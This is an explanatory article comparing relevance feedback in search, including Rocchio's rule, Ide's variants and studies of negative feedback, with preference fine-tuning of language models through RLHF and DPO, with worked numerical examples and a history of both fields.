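# Lessons from Relevance Feedback for Learning from Chosen and Rejected Examples

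## What are relevance feedback and preference fine-tuning?

Relevance feedback is a technique in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search. A person runs a query and marks some of the results as relevant or non-relevant, and the search system uses those marks to build a better query. Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Human or AI judges compare two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes the model favour the chosen answer over the rejected one.

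Search researchers have studied relevance feedback since the mid-1960s, and they know a good deal about what a system can learn from wanted and unwanted examples and how that learning fails. Preference fine-tuning of language models is much newer. Whether the older findings apply to it depends on how similarly the two methods work.

### Why searchers needed feedback

Rocchio and Salton (1965), in *Information search optimization and interactive retrieval techniques*, observed that one-shot keyword search normally gave poor results and proposed that the user help steer the search. Results are poor partly because a searcher who does not know a collection has to guess which words its documents use. Cummins (2017), in *Relevance Feedback and Query Expansion*, gives the example of "plane fuel", a clear query for which exact matching misses every document that uses "aircraft" or "jet" instead of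 "plane".

Searchers often struggle to describe what they want, but can usually tell at a glance whether a document is useful. Ruthven and Lalmas (2003), in *A survey on the use of relevance feedback for information access systems*, trace relevance feedback to this gap. The gap is clearest in image search, since few people can put the image they want into words. In an example from Stanford NLP's *Relevance feedback and pseudo relevance feedback*, a user searches for "bike", selects four of the returned pictures, and gets a far more precise set on the next search.

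The procedure is a cycle. The system returns results for a first query, the user marks some of them, and the system computes a new query from the marks and uses it to retrieve new results. Each pass through the cycle is an iteration, and the user can do as many as they want.

### Queries and documents as vectors

To improve a query by calculation, a system must represent it as numbers. The vector-space model represents each document as a vector, which is a list of weights, one for each term in the collection's vocabulary. A term typically gets a high weight if it occurs often in the document and is rare in the rest of the collection. A term that does not occur in the document gets 0. The query is represented in the same way. To score a document, the system multiplies the document's weight for each term by the query's weight for that term and adds up the products. It then ranks documents by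 this sum, called the dot product.

Stanford NLP's *Queries as vectors* scores three novels this way against the query "jealous gossip". *Wuthering Heights* scores highest at 0.509, followed by *Pride and Prejudice* at 0.085 and *Sense and Sensibility* at 0.074. The example uses three coordinates, whereas a real system has one for each word in its vocabulary.

In a similar toy example for feedback, the vocabulary is "jaguar", "forest" and "engine", in that order. Someone who wants to read about the animal types "jaguar", so the query is (1, 0, 0). The collection holds a car review with weights (0.8, 0, 0.6), a wildlife article with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a field report with weights (0, 1, 0), where the animal appears only as "the big cat". The car review scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and comes first. The wildlife article scores 0.6. The field report scores 0, so the search misses it.

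### The Rocchio update

If the system knew every relevant document in advance, it could compute an ideal query: the average of the relevant documents minus the average of the non-relevant ones. It does not know them, of course, since they are what the search is for. Rocchio's rule applies the same subtraction to the few documents that the user has judged, and keeps the original query in the sum:

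new query = α × old query + β × average relevant document − γ × average non-relevant document

The three weights control how much each part of the formula affects the new query. Alpha (α) keeps the query close to what the user first typed, beta (β) moves it towards the relevant documents, and gamma (γ) moves it away from the non-relevant ones. Rocchio's original formula had no such weights, which is equivalent to setting all three to 1; later researchers added them. A system with many judged documents can use a larger β and γ, according to the textbook passage that OHSU's *Relevance Feedback* reproduces. Cummins suggests α = 1.0, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15, with γ the smallest because relevant examples are more useful than non-relevant ones.

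Suppose the user marks the wildlife article as relevant and the car review as non-relevant. With Cummins's weights the new query comes out as follows:

- jaguar: 1.0 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.15 × 0.8 = 1.33
- forest: 1.0 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 0 = 0.60
- engine: 1.0 × 0 + 0.75 × 0 − 0.15 × 0.6 = −0.09, which becomes 0

The last line follows the method's convention of replacing any negative weight with 0. The system now scores the collection again with the query (1.33, 0.60, 0).

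| Document | Weights (jaguar, forest, engine) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car review | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Wildlife article | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| Field report | (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The wildlife article now ranks above the car review, but the user had already seen both. The more useful change is that the field report now has a score, even though it doesn't contain the word the user typed. Its score comes from "forest", a new query term taken from the relevant article. The negative weight for "engine", the non-relevant review's one distinctive word, was set to 0, so the review's only effect was to lower the weight of "jaguar", a word the user wanted.

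Rocchio applied the formula cautiously. Harman reports in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques* that, in experiments on a very small collection, Rocchio added a new term to the query only if it occurred in at least half of the relevant documents and in more relevant than non-relevant ones. The results were very positive, but Salton and Buckley (1990) warn in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback* that a badly designed reformulation can easily make a search worse.

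Robertson and Sparck Jones (1976), in *Relevance weighting of search terms*, started from probability instead of geometry. In the version of their method that became standard, a query term's weight is the logarithm of a ratio, the odds that the term appears in a relevant document divided by the odds that it appears in a non-relevant one. A document's score is the sum of the weights of its query terms. A term that occurs in three in four relevant documents (odds of 3) and one in ten non-relevant documents (odds of 1/9) gets the weight log 27, or about 3.3.

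### Scoring a ranked list

Retrieval researchers judge such methods with two basic measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents in the collection that the system retrieves. A system can raise one while lowering the other. For example, returning the whole collection gives perfect recall but very low precision.

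Neither measure accounts for the order of the results, which matters a lot to someone reading down a list. Average precision accounts for order by taking the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counting 0 for any that the system never retrieved, and averaging these values. Suppose three documents are relevant to a query, and the system puts one at rank 1, puts another at rank 4, and misses the third. Precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. If the second document were at rank 2 instead, average precision would be 0.67.

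Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for a set of queries. According to Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a single system's score commonly ranges from 0.1 on one query to 0.7 on another. A gain in MAP over a handful of queries is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference fine-tuning is based on much the same observation about people as relevance feedback. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing one for a language model to imitate, which takes expertise and time. Before this stage, the model has normally trained on a huge body of text and then on a smaller set of good answers. It produces two answers to each prompt, and a judge picks one. Each comparison gives a triple of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer.

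Something has to turn these choices into a training signal, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

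Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A reward lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Judges can therefore disagree, most often when the rewards are close. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, a property that becomes useful below.

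Nobody can observe the hidden rewards, so developers train a second network to estimate them. This reward model is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss for each pair is −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ). The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when it scores the rejected answer higher.

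In the next stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The name for the whole pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Left to itself this stage would go wrong, because the reward model has seen only a certain range of answers and its scores mean little outside that range. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

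average reward − β × (divergence of the model from the reference model)

The reference model is a fixed copy of the language model from before this stage. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when each answer has the same probability under both models. This β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in Rocchio's rule. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty keeps the model to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

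### The DPO loss

RLHF is cumbersome. It involves several models and requires fresh answers throughout training, and according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the outcome. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. Its derivation is short. The penalised objective above has an exact best solution:

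π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The symbol π(y | x) stands for the probability that a model gives to answer y after prompt x. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As it is a sum over every possible answer, it is very costly to estimate, and this makes the formula hard to use as it stands. Solving the equation for the reward gives:

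r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. Bradley-Terry looks only at the difference between two rewards, and the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the judges' preferences in terms of probabilities that the language models themselves supply. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training in the place of the best model, which gives the DPO loss for one pair:

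loss = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

- x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one (for "win" and "lose").
- π_θ is the model in training, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- π_ref is the reference model, which stays fixed.
- β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model.
- σ is the logistic function, and log is the natural logarithm.

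Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs. At the start, the model and the reference are usually identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference inside σ is 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. Each training step is meant to raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one, much as Rocchio's rule moves a query toward relevant documents and away from nonrelevant ones.

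Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than a standard form of RLHF, and it matched or beat that method in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

### Where the judgements come from, and how often

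Search researchers sort feedback by its source. Explicit feedback comes from people who mark results knowing that the system will use their marks. Implicit feedback is inferred from behaviour, such as clicks or time spent on a page. In pseudo-relevance feedback, the system treats its own top results as relevant and uses them to update the query, without feedback from a person. Ruthven and Lalmas describe an early version by Croft and Harper from 1979. According to lecture slides from Birkbeck, University of London, implicit feedback is usually less reliable than explicit feedback but more useful than pseudo-relevance feedback.

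The same division applies to language models, though less cleanly. Paid annotators who compare answers give explicit feedback, while inferring preferences from what users do with the answers would be implicit feedback. Many developers also have an AI model compare answers, following instructions written by people. When the model judges its own answers, this is close to pseudo-relevance feedback, but the instructions add some human judgement that is missing when a search engine just assumes its top results are relevant.

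The two fields also differ in how often they collect feedback. Relevance feedback was a repeated cycle from the beginning, while DPO in its basic form has a single round. The reference model writes the answers, judges compare them, and the model trains on that fixed set. The model changes during training, but the pairs still contain answers from its earlier version. Developers often skip collecting new comparisons and reuse a public set, whose answers may come from another model. Iterative alignment repeats the cycle, as relevance feedback does. After each round, the updated model writes new answers, judges compare them, and training resumes on the new comparisons.

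Rocchio's rule is still used beyond the word-count systems it came from. Hagen, Potthast and colleagues (2023), in *Queries*, teach it as an option for any retrieval model that represents queries as vectors, including neural search engines, whose vector coordinates are learned features instead of words. Clicks suit web search, where heavy traffic makes up for their unreliability. Reward models and DPO were standard textbook material by 2025 and are very probably both still in use in 2026, but the companies with the strongest models seldom publish enough about their training to show how much they use each.

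## Is preference fine-tuning a form of relevance feedback?

In one simple case, a DPO step and a Rocchio update are the same calculation. The answers must be a single token long (a word or piece of a word), and training must be able to directly adjust the model's internal representation of the prompt. Preference fine-tuning in practice usually meets neither condition, and it grew out of a different line of research.

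### The one-token case

A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. It also stores a vector W(y) of the same length for every token y in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, the model computes the dot product of h with each token's vector, just as a search engine scores documents against a query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

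π(y | x) = exp( h · W(y) ) / S(x)

S(x) is the sum of exp( h · W(y) ) over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In logarithms, log π(y | x) = h · W(y) − log S(x). The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels from the difference between the chosen token c and the rejected token r:

log π(c | x) − log π(r | x) = h · ( W(c) − W(r) )

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, derive this identity to study what DPO does inside a model, and Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, write out every step. The DPO loss depends on the model only through this gap. If g is the same gap under the reference model, the loss for one pair is:

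loss = −log σ( β ( h · ( W(c) − W(r) ) − g ) )

Gradient descent lowers a loss by taking a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest. With a step size η, the step on h is:

new h = h + η β s × ( W(c) − W(r) ), where s = σ( β ( g − h · ( W(c) − W(r) ) ) )

This is Rocchio's rule, with the hidden vector as the query and the token vectors as the documents. The old query keeps a weight of 1, and the positive and negative examples both get the weight ηβs. At the first step, the model still equals the reference, so s is 0.5 for every pair. If judges have compared several pairs of answers to the same prompt, that step adds a multiple of the average chosen vector minus the average rejected vector, as in Rocchio's rule.

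Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", the chosen answer is "Canberra" and the rejected answer is "Sydney". Real hidden vectors have thousands of coordinates with no clear meanings, but in this example vectors have two, the first for being Australian and the second for being a capital. The vocabulary has three tokens, and ηβs is 0.5. The prompt's hidden vector is (1, 0), Canberra's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and Sydney's is (0.8, 0). The new hidden vector is (1, 0) + 0.5 × ((0.6, 0.8) − (0.8, 0)) = (0.9, 0.4).

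| Token | Vector | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.86 | 36% | 40% |
| Sydney | (0.8, 0) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 44% | 35% |
| Ottawa | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.40 | 20% | 25% |

Canberra overtakes Sydney, as intended. But Ottawa also gains, although no one judged it, because its vector points in much the same direction as Canberra's minus Sydney's. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that this holds in general for one-token answers. The larger the dot product of an unjudged token's vector with W(c) − W(r), the more its log-probability rises relative to other unjudged tokens. The field report in the jaguar example rose for the same reason, but that feedback was meant to find unjudged documents, whereas here the effect favours a wrong answer.

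### How large a step

Rocchio's rule has no equivalent of the factor s. A document that the searcher marks as non-relevant shifts the query by the same amount whether the query ranked it first or last. In DPO, s shrinks towards 0 as the model learns to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, so pairs that the model has already learned lose their influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

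However, the factor s measures progress since the reference model, not whether the model now ranks the pair correctly. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, whether the reference model ranks it well or badly. It then falls slowly, and with β at 0.1, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has to grow about 22,000-fold before s drops to 0.27.

The equal weights are also unusual by the standards of search. Cummins's suggested settings give non-relevant documents a fifth of the weight of relevant ones. DPO has no setting for the relative weight, because its loss subtracts one log-probability from the other. Razin and colleagues list several later variants that treat chosen and rejected answers differently, including some that add a separate reward for raising the probability of the chosen answer.

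### Can training move the hidden vector freely?

The derivation assumes that training can change h directly. A search engine can change a query directly because the query is a stored list of weights. A language model computes h from each prompt through many layers of weights shared across all prompts, and training changes those weights.

Razin and colleagues explicitly make the same simplification by treating every hidden vector as a free parameter. Theorists had already used this simplification to study other aspects of deep learning. It also has some practical support, because a measure that Razin and colleagues derived from it correctly predicted which training pairs would cause the most trouble in real models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

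Without the simplification, and with the token vectors held still, a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes the hidden vector by roughly:

η β s × K × ( W(c) − W(r) )

K is a square matrix that depends on the network and the prompt. Rocchio's rule corresponds to the special case in which K leaves every vector unchanged. In a real network, K stretches some directions and shrinks others, so h may move in a very different direction from W(c) − W(r). Even so, K is such that a small enough step never shrinks the gap between the two answers.

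Raina and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two public preference datasets, then compared its final-layer hidden vectors on held-out prompts before and after training. The changes nearly all pointed the same way, and their cosine similarity to the average change was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96 (1 means an identical direction). Adding the average change to the original model's hidden vectors made its behaviour more like the trained model's, and subtracting it from the trained model's vectors nearly restored the original behaviour.

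This is mixed evidence for the resemblance to Rocchio. The identity gives a different direction for each pair of tokens, and Jafari and colleagues point out that it doesn't by itself imply a common direction when the pairs vary. A search engine that added the same few terms to every query, whatever the user had marked, would not be doing relevance feedback. The experiment supports the idea that DPO acts largely by adding a vector, but gives much less support to the idea that each prompt receives its own correction. Raina and colleagues also conclude that DPO teaches models how to behave and not what to believe, which is a stronger claim than measurements of hidden vectors can establish.

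### Where the likeness fails

A search engine ranks documents that already exist. In the jaguar example, adding the term "forest" helped because someone had written a report containing it, and would have done no harm if nobody had. A language model is not limited to a collection and gives some probability to every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Moving the model towards the chosen answer therefore always raises the probability of other texts, including false ones and ones that nobody has written or judged.

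The judgements also differ. A searcher who marks a document relevant judges it useful, while a judge who picks one of two answers only judges it better than the other. Both answers may be bad, but DPO still moves the model towards the chosen one.

A more serious difference is how long the change lasts. Relevance feedback changes one query for one user, and in its basic form the change disappears when the search ends, so bad feedback spoils only that search. DPO changes weights that the model will use for every future prompt from every user.

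The token vectors W(y) are among those weights. Rocchio's rule moves only the query, but DPO also moves the token vectors unless the developer freezes them. It moves the chosen token's vector towards the hidden vector and the rejected token's vector away from it. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) analyses DPO by following these movements. In the Australian example, they cause a correct judgement about one prompt to produce an error on another. Applied to the token vectors, the same step changes Canberra's from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.1, 0.8) and Sydney's from (0.8, 0) to (0.3, 0). Suppose the prompt "The largest city in Australia is" has the hidden vector (0.9, 0.1). Before the step, Sydney correctly scores higher, with 0.72 to Canberra's 0.62. Afterwards, Canberra wrongly scores higher, with 1.07 to Sydney's 0.27.

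Razin and colleagues show that the strength of this spillover depends on the dot product of the two prompts' hidden vectors. They found that these products are almost always positive for prompts from the same dataset, and for one set of prompts every product was positive in all three models tested. Judgements on one prompt can therefore easily affect the others. This spillover is a risk, but it also makes preference fine-tuning worthwhile. Users will rarely type the exact prompts in the training data, so a correction that applied only to its own prompt, as Rocchio's does, would be nearly useless.

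Probabilities also behave differently from search scores. A document's score depends only on the query and that document, so any number of documents can gain at once, whereas a language model's probabilities add up to 1, so one answer can gain only if others lose. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier theorem that preference optimisation amounts to fitting a single probability distribution over all possible texts, given enough comparisons to cover them.

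In the example with three tokens, Canberra's score rises by 0.26, but log S(x) rises by about 0.16, so Canberra's log-probability rises by only 0.10. If the scores of other tokens had risen faster, Canberra's probability could have fallen even as its lead over Sydney grew. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this, because S(x) cancels out of it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the loss falls when the chosen answer's shift relative to the reference model exceeds the rejected answer's. That can happen while both probabilities fall, which makes likelihood displacement possible.

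### Answers of more than one token

Most answers contain more than one token, and the model computes a new hidden vector before each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it depends on several hidden vectors, and no single vector acts as the query any longer.

Suppose the chosen answer is "It is Canberra, not Sydney" and the rejected one is "It is Sydney, the largest city". The model gives the opening words "It is" the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the gap and don't affect the step. The answers first differ at the third word. The context before that word is identical, so both answers share one hidden vector and S(x) cancels as before. The step there is an exact Rocchio step towards "Canberra" and away from "Sydney". Jafari and colleagues note that the identity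 holds exactly only at this point.

From the fourth word on, the two answers have different contexts and so different hidden vectors, and the normalising terms no longer cancel. According to the formulas of Razin and colleagues, the hidden vector at each of these positions in the chosen answer moves towards the vector of the token that comes next and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. In the rejected answer the directions are reversed. These steps still have Rocchio's form of one vector minus another, but the weighted average has replaced the judged alternative.

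So DPO can raise the probability of a word in one position and lower it in another. It lowers the probability of "Sydney" as the third word of the rejected answer and raises it as the last word of the chosen one. Rocchio's rule cannot do this because it gives each term a single weight. But both methods apply one judgement to a whole text. Rocchio's rule adds every term of a relevant document to the query, even if only one paragraph was useful, and DPO rewards every token of a chosen answer after the point of divergence, even if the judge liked only one sentence.

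### Steering vectors

The closest modern relative of Rocchio's rule is probably a technique that leaves the model's weights alone. A steering vector is a vector that a developer adds to a model's activations, the numbers inside one of its layers, while it writes an answer. In the version known as contrastive activation addition, or "difference in means" steering, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes, the rule is:

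new activation = old activation + m × ( average on wanted examples − average on unwanted examples )

The multiplier m sets the strength. This is Rocchio's formula with equal positive and negative weights, and the developer can undo the change by leaving the vector out. But the examples usually come from many prompts, whereas Rocchio averages documents that one user judged for one query. According to *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), the method uses hundreds of preference pairs to reduce noise. That paper's own method learns the vector by preference optimisation instead of averaging, which places it between Rocchio's rule and DPO. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) extracts candidate directions from preference pairs without training and selects the one that best matches the average activation on chosen answers.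 *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) reports that this method's results on mathematics and code were competitive with or better than DPO's. Steering is less dependable as a general tool, since it works much better for some traits than for others and its effects weaken when a developer combines several vectors. The same subtraction also works on model weights. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains one model towards a quality such as helpfulness and another away from it, then subtracts the second model's weights from the first's.

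### Descent or convergence?

The formulas are similar, but they came from separate lines of research. The search line led from Rocchio's rule to text classification. To sort documents by topic, researchers computed a vector for each topic by averaging the vectors of the documents on that topic and subtracting a fraction of the average of the rest. They then assigned each new document to the topic whose vector it matched best. These vectors served as a lasting model rather than one person's query. In 1997 the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims published a probabilistic analysis of this classifier. A year later he compared it with support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, and the support vector machines did better.

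Joachims then returned to search with *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002). He argued that a click is a poor sign of relevance in itself, since people tend to click on whatever is near the top, but a fairly good sign of preference. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks on the third probably prefers it to them. He trained a ranking function on such pairs with a support vector machine. He represented each pair as the preferred document's features minus the other's, and the learned weights are a weighted sum of these differences. The subtraction is similar to Rocchio's, but the mathematics came from support vector machines, and the weights apply to all queries.

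This work helped to establish learning to rank, the field that trains ranking functions from examples. In 2005 Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft introduced RankNet, a neural network that scores documents. When one document is known to be better than another, the network's training loss is −log σ(score of the better document − score of the other). Reward models in RLHF use the same loss, with answers in place of documents. Learning to rank is therefore closer to preference fine-tuning than relevance feedback is. It can use relative judgements and the same logistic loss, and it makes lasting changes to weights used for every query. Unlike preference fine-tuning, it only ranks existing documents.

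The other line began in statistics, with the model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Much later, reinforcement learning researchers began using comparisons to train systems on tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, fitted a reward model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, and trained agents to maximize the predicted reward. The paper presents its approach as continuing earlier work on preference-based reinforcement learning. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and the DPO paper takes its description of the RLHF pipeline from their work.

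Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF for language models as combining two bodies of work, one on training language models with reinforcement learning and the other on learning from human preferences in general. In their related-work section, they do not mention relevance feedback, Rocchio or learning to rank for search, but they do discuss dueling bandits, problems in which a system learns by comparing two options at a time. Yisong Yue and Joachims had introduced these in 2009 as a way to improve search engines from users' clicks. Rafailov and colleagues mention them mainly for contrast, because a dueling bandit, unlike basic DPO, receives new judgements as it learns.

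Preference fine-tuning therefore converged with relevance feedback rather than descending from it, though there was a little contact between the fields. The two fields arrived at the same statistics more than once. When judges rank several items instead of two, the search loss ListMLE, from 2008, and Rafailov and colleagues' extension of DPO both use the Plackett-Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley-Terry. Deliberate borrowing came later. For example, *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats the language model as a retriever and the reward model as a reranker, and replaces DPO's pairwise loss with losses from learning to rank.

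## How useful were non-relevant examples in search?

Non-relevant examples helped search a little, but much less than relevant ones did. A small amount of negative feedback often improved on the results from relevant documents alone, while a large amount could do harm. Three separate problems explain most of this. Non-relevant documents are too varied for one average to represent them, some kinds of query cannot mark a word as unwanted, and systems often treat unjudged documents as non-relevant.

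### Early safeguards

Rocchio limited the influence of non-relevant documents from the start by requiring new terms to occur in more relevant documents than non-relevant ones. Ruthven and Lalmas add that he exempted the original query terms from this test and tried to use equal numbers of relevant and non-relevant documents. Under these rules, non-relevant documents could only keep new terms out of the query.

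Another safeguard was to delete negative term weights. The lecture slides *Introduction to Information Retrieval* justify this by saying that a negative weight makes no sense in the vector-space model, but a dot product works just as well with negative weights. Deleting them also greatly limits the effect of non-relevant documents, which can then only weaken words that came from the query or from relevant documents. The system therefore cannot learn to avoid particular words.

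Eleanor Ide, who extended Rocchio's experiments in work published in 1971, tried using fewer non-relevant documents. One of her variants, "Ide dec-hi", adds the vectors of all the relevant documents to the query and subtracts only the vector of the highest-ranked non-relevant document. Ruthven and Lalmas report that this variant was not much better than Rocchio's formula on average but improved more of the queries. Ide also tried feedback from relevant documents alone, which worked best for some queries, while others did better with some negative feedback added.

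Ide's variant did very well in a larger comparison by Salton and Buckley, who tested twelve feedback methods on six collections of between 1,033 and 12,684 documents. Each method used relevance judgements on the top 15 results of an initial search. Salton and Buckley removed those 15 documents before scoring, so that no method could gain by promoting documents the user had already seen. Counting variants, they ranked 72 procedures, and a version of Ide dec-hi came first on five of the six collections. On the five collections with similar patterns of results, it raised precision by an average of 87%, compared with 70% for Rocchio's rule with β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, and 68% for a version of Ide's method that subtracts every non-relevant document.

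Dec-hi, which subtracts only the top-ranked non-relevant document, may have beaten the version that subtracts all of them because it chose the right document, or simply because it subtracted so much less. Ide's methods add and subtract whole documents without averaging them. If 5 of the 15 judged documents are relevant, both versions add 5 vectors, but dec-hi subtracts 1 and the other subtracts 10. Salton and Buckley did not test subtracting one non-relevant document chosen at random, which would have separated the two explanations.

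### The customary weights

Salton and Buckley also tried three settings of Rocchio's rule. Weighting relevant documents at 0.75 and non-relevant ones at 0.25 worked better than weighting them equally or ignoring the non-relevant ones. Some negative feedback therefore helped, but equal weighting, which is built into DPO, gave it too much influence.

Cummins recommends values of 0.75 and 0.15, which favor relevant documents even more strongly, by 5 to 1, the same ratio as in the dec-hi example above. These values are rules of thumb, but there are good reasons for the imbalance. A relevant document supplies words that can lead to other relevant documents. A non-relevant one supplies at best words to avoid, and a system that deletes negative weights loses most of those. Relevant documents also tend to resemble each other because they share a topic, so an average of a few is a fair guide to the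 rest, whereas documents can be non-relevant in many different ways.

### When every result is wrong

A user whose first page of results is useless can mark only non-relevant documents. In *A Study of Methods for Negative Relevance Feedback*, Wang, Fang and Zhai (2008) examined whether feedback could still help. They assumed that the user had found all of the top ten results non-relevant, and they used those ten documents to rerank the next 1,000.

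Their data came from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme in which research groups test search methods on shared collections. One collection held about 528,000 news articles, with 249 queries, and the other about 1.25 million government web pages, with 125 queries. Only 25 or 26 queries failed completely on the news articles, and 54 or 63 on the web pages, depending on the retrieval method. So the researchers made more hard queries out of easier ones by deleting relevant documents from the collection until the top ten results contained none.

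They began with Rocchio's rule. For each query, they went down the ranking until they had passed ten non-relevant documents, used everything up to that point as feedback, and tried many values of β and γ. MAP rose dramatically whenever the relevant documents had some weight. When β was 0, so that only non-relevant documents counted, every value of γ lowered MAP. Negative-only feedback did slightly better in a separate test on queries that had failed naturally. With the best value of γ, it raised MAP from 0.0290 to 0.0301 on the web pages and lowered it from 0.0223 to 0.0222 on the news articles.

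### Non-relevant documents do not form a cluster

Wang and colleagues tested their suspicion that non-relevant documents have too little in common. For each query, they built one profile of word probabilities from the relevant documents near the top of the ranking and another from the non-relevant ones. They then measured how closely the next 50 documents matched each profile. A useful profile of non-relevant documents would match other non-relevant documents much better than it matched relevant ones.

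| Profile built from | Similarity to relevant documents | Similarity to non-relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | 0.0039 | 0.0024 |
| All non-relevant documents together | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |
| Each non-relevant document separately | 0.0081 | 0.0096 |

The relevant profile matched unseen relevant documents about 60% better than non-relevant ones. The single non-relevant profile matched non-relevant documents only 6% better than relevant ones, so it was nearly useless for telling the two apart. With a separate profile for each non-relevant document, the difference grew to 19%.

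In a variant of the jaguar example, suppose the ten bad results for "jaguar" are about ten different things, such as a car, a football team and a guitar. Each has a weight of 0.6 for "jaguar" and 0.8 for a word of its own. In their average, "jaguar" keeps its weight of 0.6, but each of the other words shrinks to 0.08. The query is what the bad results most share, because the system used it to find them, so subtracting their average mostly subtracts the query.

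An unseen car review with the same weights as the first has a dot product with the average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.42. An unseen wildlife article with weights of 0.6 for "jaguar" and 0.8 for "forest" has a dot product of 0.36, so the system would penalise both by nearly the same amount. If it instead compares each document with the most similar of the ten bad results, the car review scores 1.00 and the wildlife article still scores 0.36.

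This is essentially the method that worked best on the news articles. Wang and colleagues kept the original query, built a separate negative model from each of the ten documents, and penalised each unseen document according to the negative model it matched most closely. They tested the method in the vector-space model and in a language model, which in search research is a list of word probabilities, far simpler than the models behind chatbots. The query and each document have their own list, and the system ranks documents by how well their lists fit the query's. The table gives MAP for the queries that had failed naturally.

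| Method | News, language model | News, vectors | Web, language model | Web, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.0293 | 0.0223 | 0.0257 | 0.0290 |
| Negative examples subtracted from the query | 0.0325 | 0.0222 | 0.0297 | 0.0301 |
| One negative model for all ten documents | 0.0330 | 0.0226 | 0.0289 | 0.0298 |
| One negative model per document | 0.0363 | 0.0233 | 0.0311 | 0.0290 |

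The best result raised average precision by 24%, from 0.0293 to 0.0363, which is still very low. For a query with just one relevant document, that would mean moving it from about rank 34 to about rank 28. The first relevant document tended to move up noticeably, but the share of relevant documents in the next ten results stayed at 7.6%, or less than one per page. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best settings for each method on the same queries they report.

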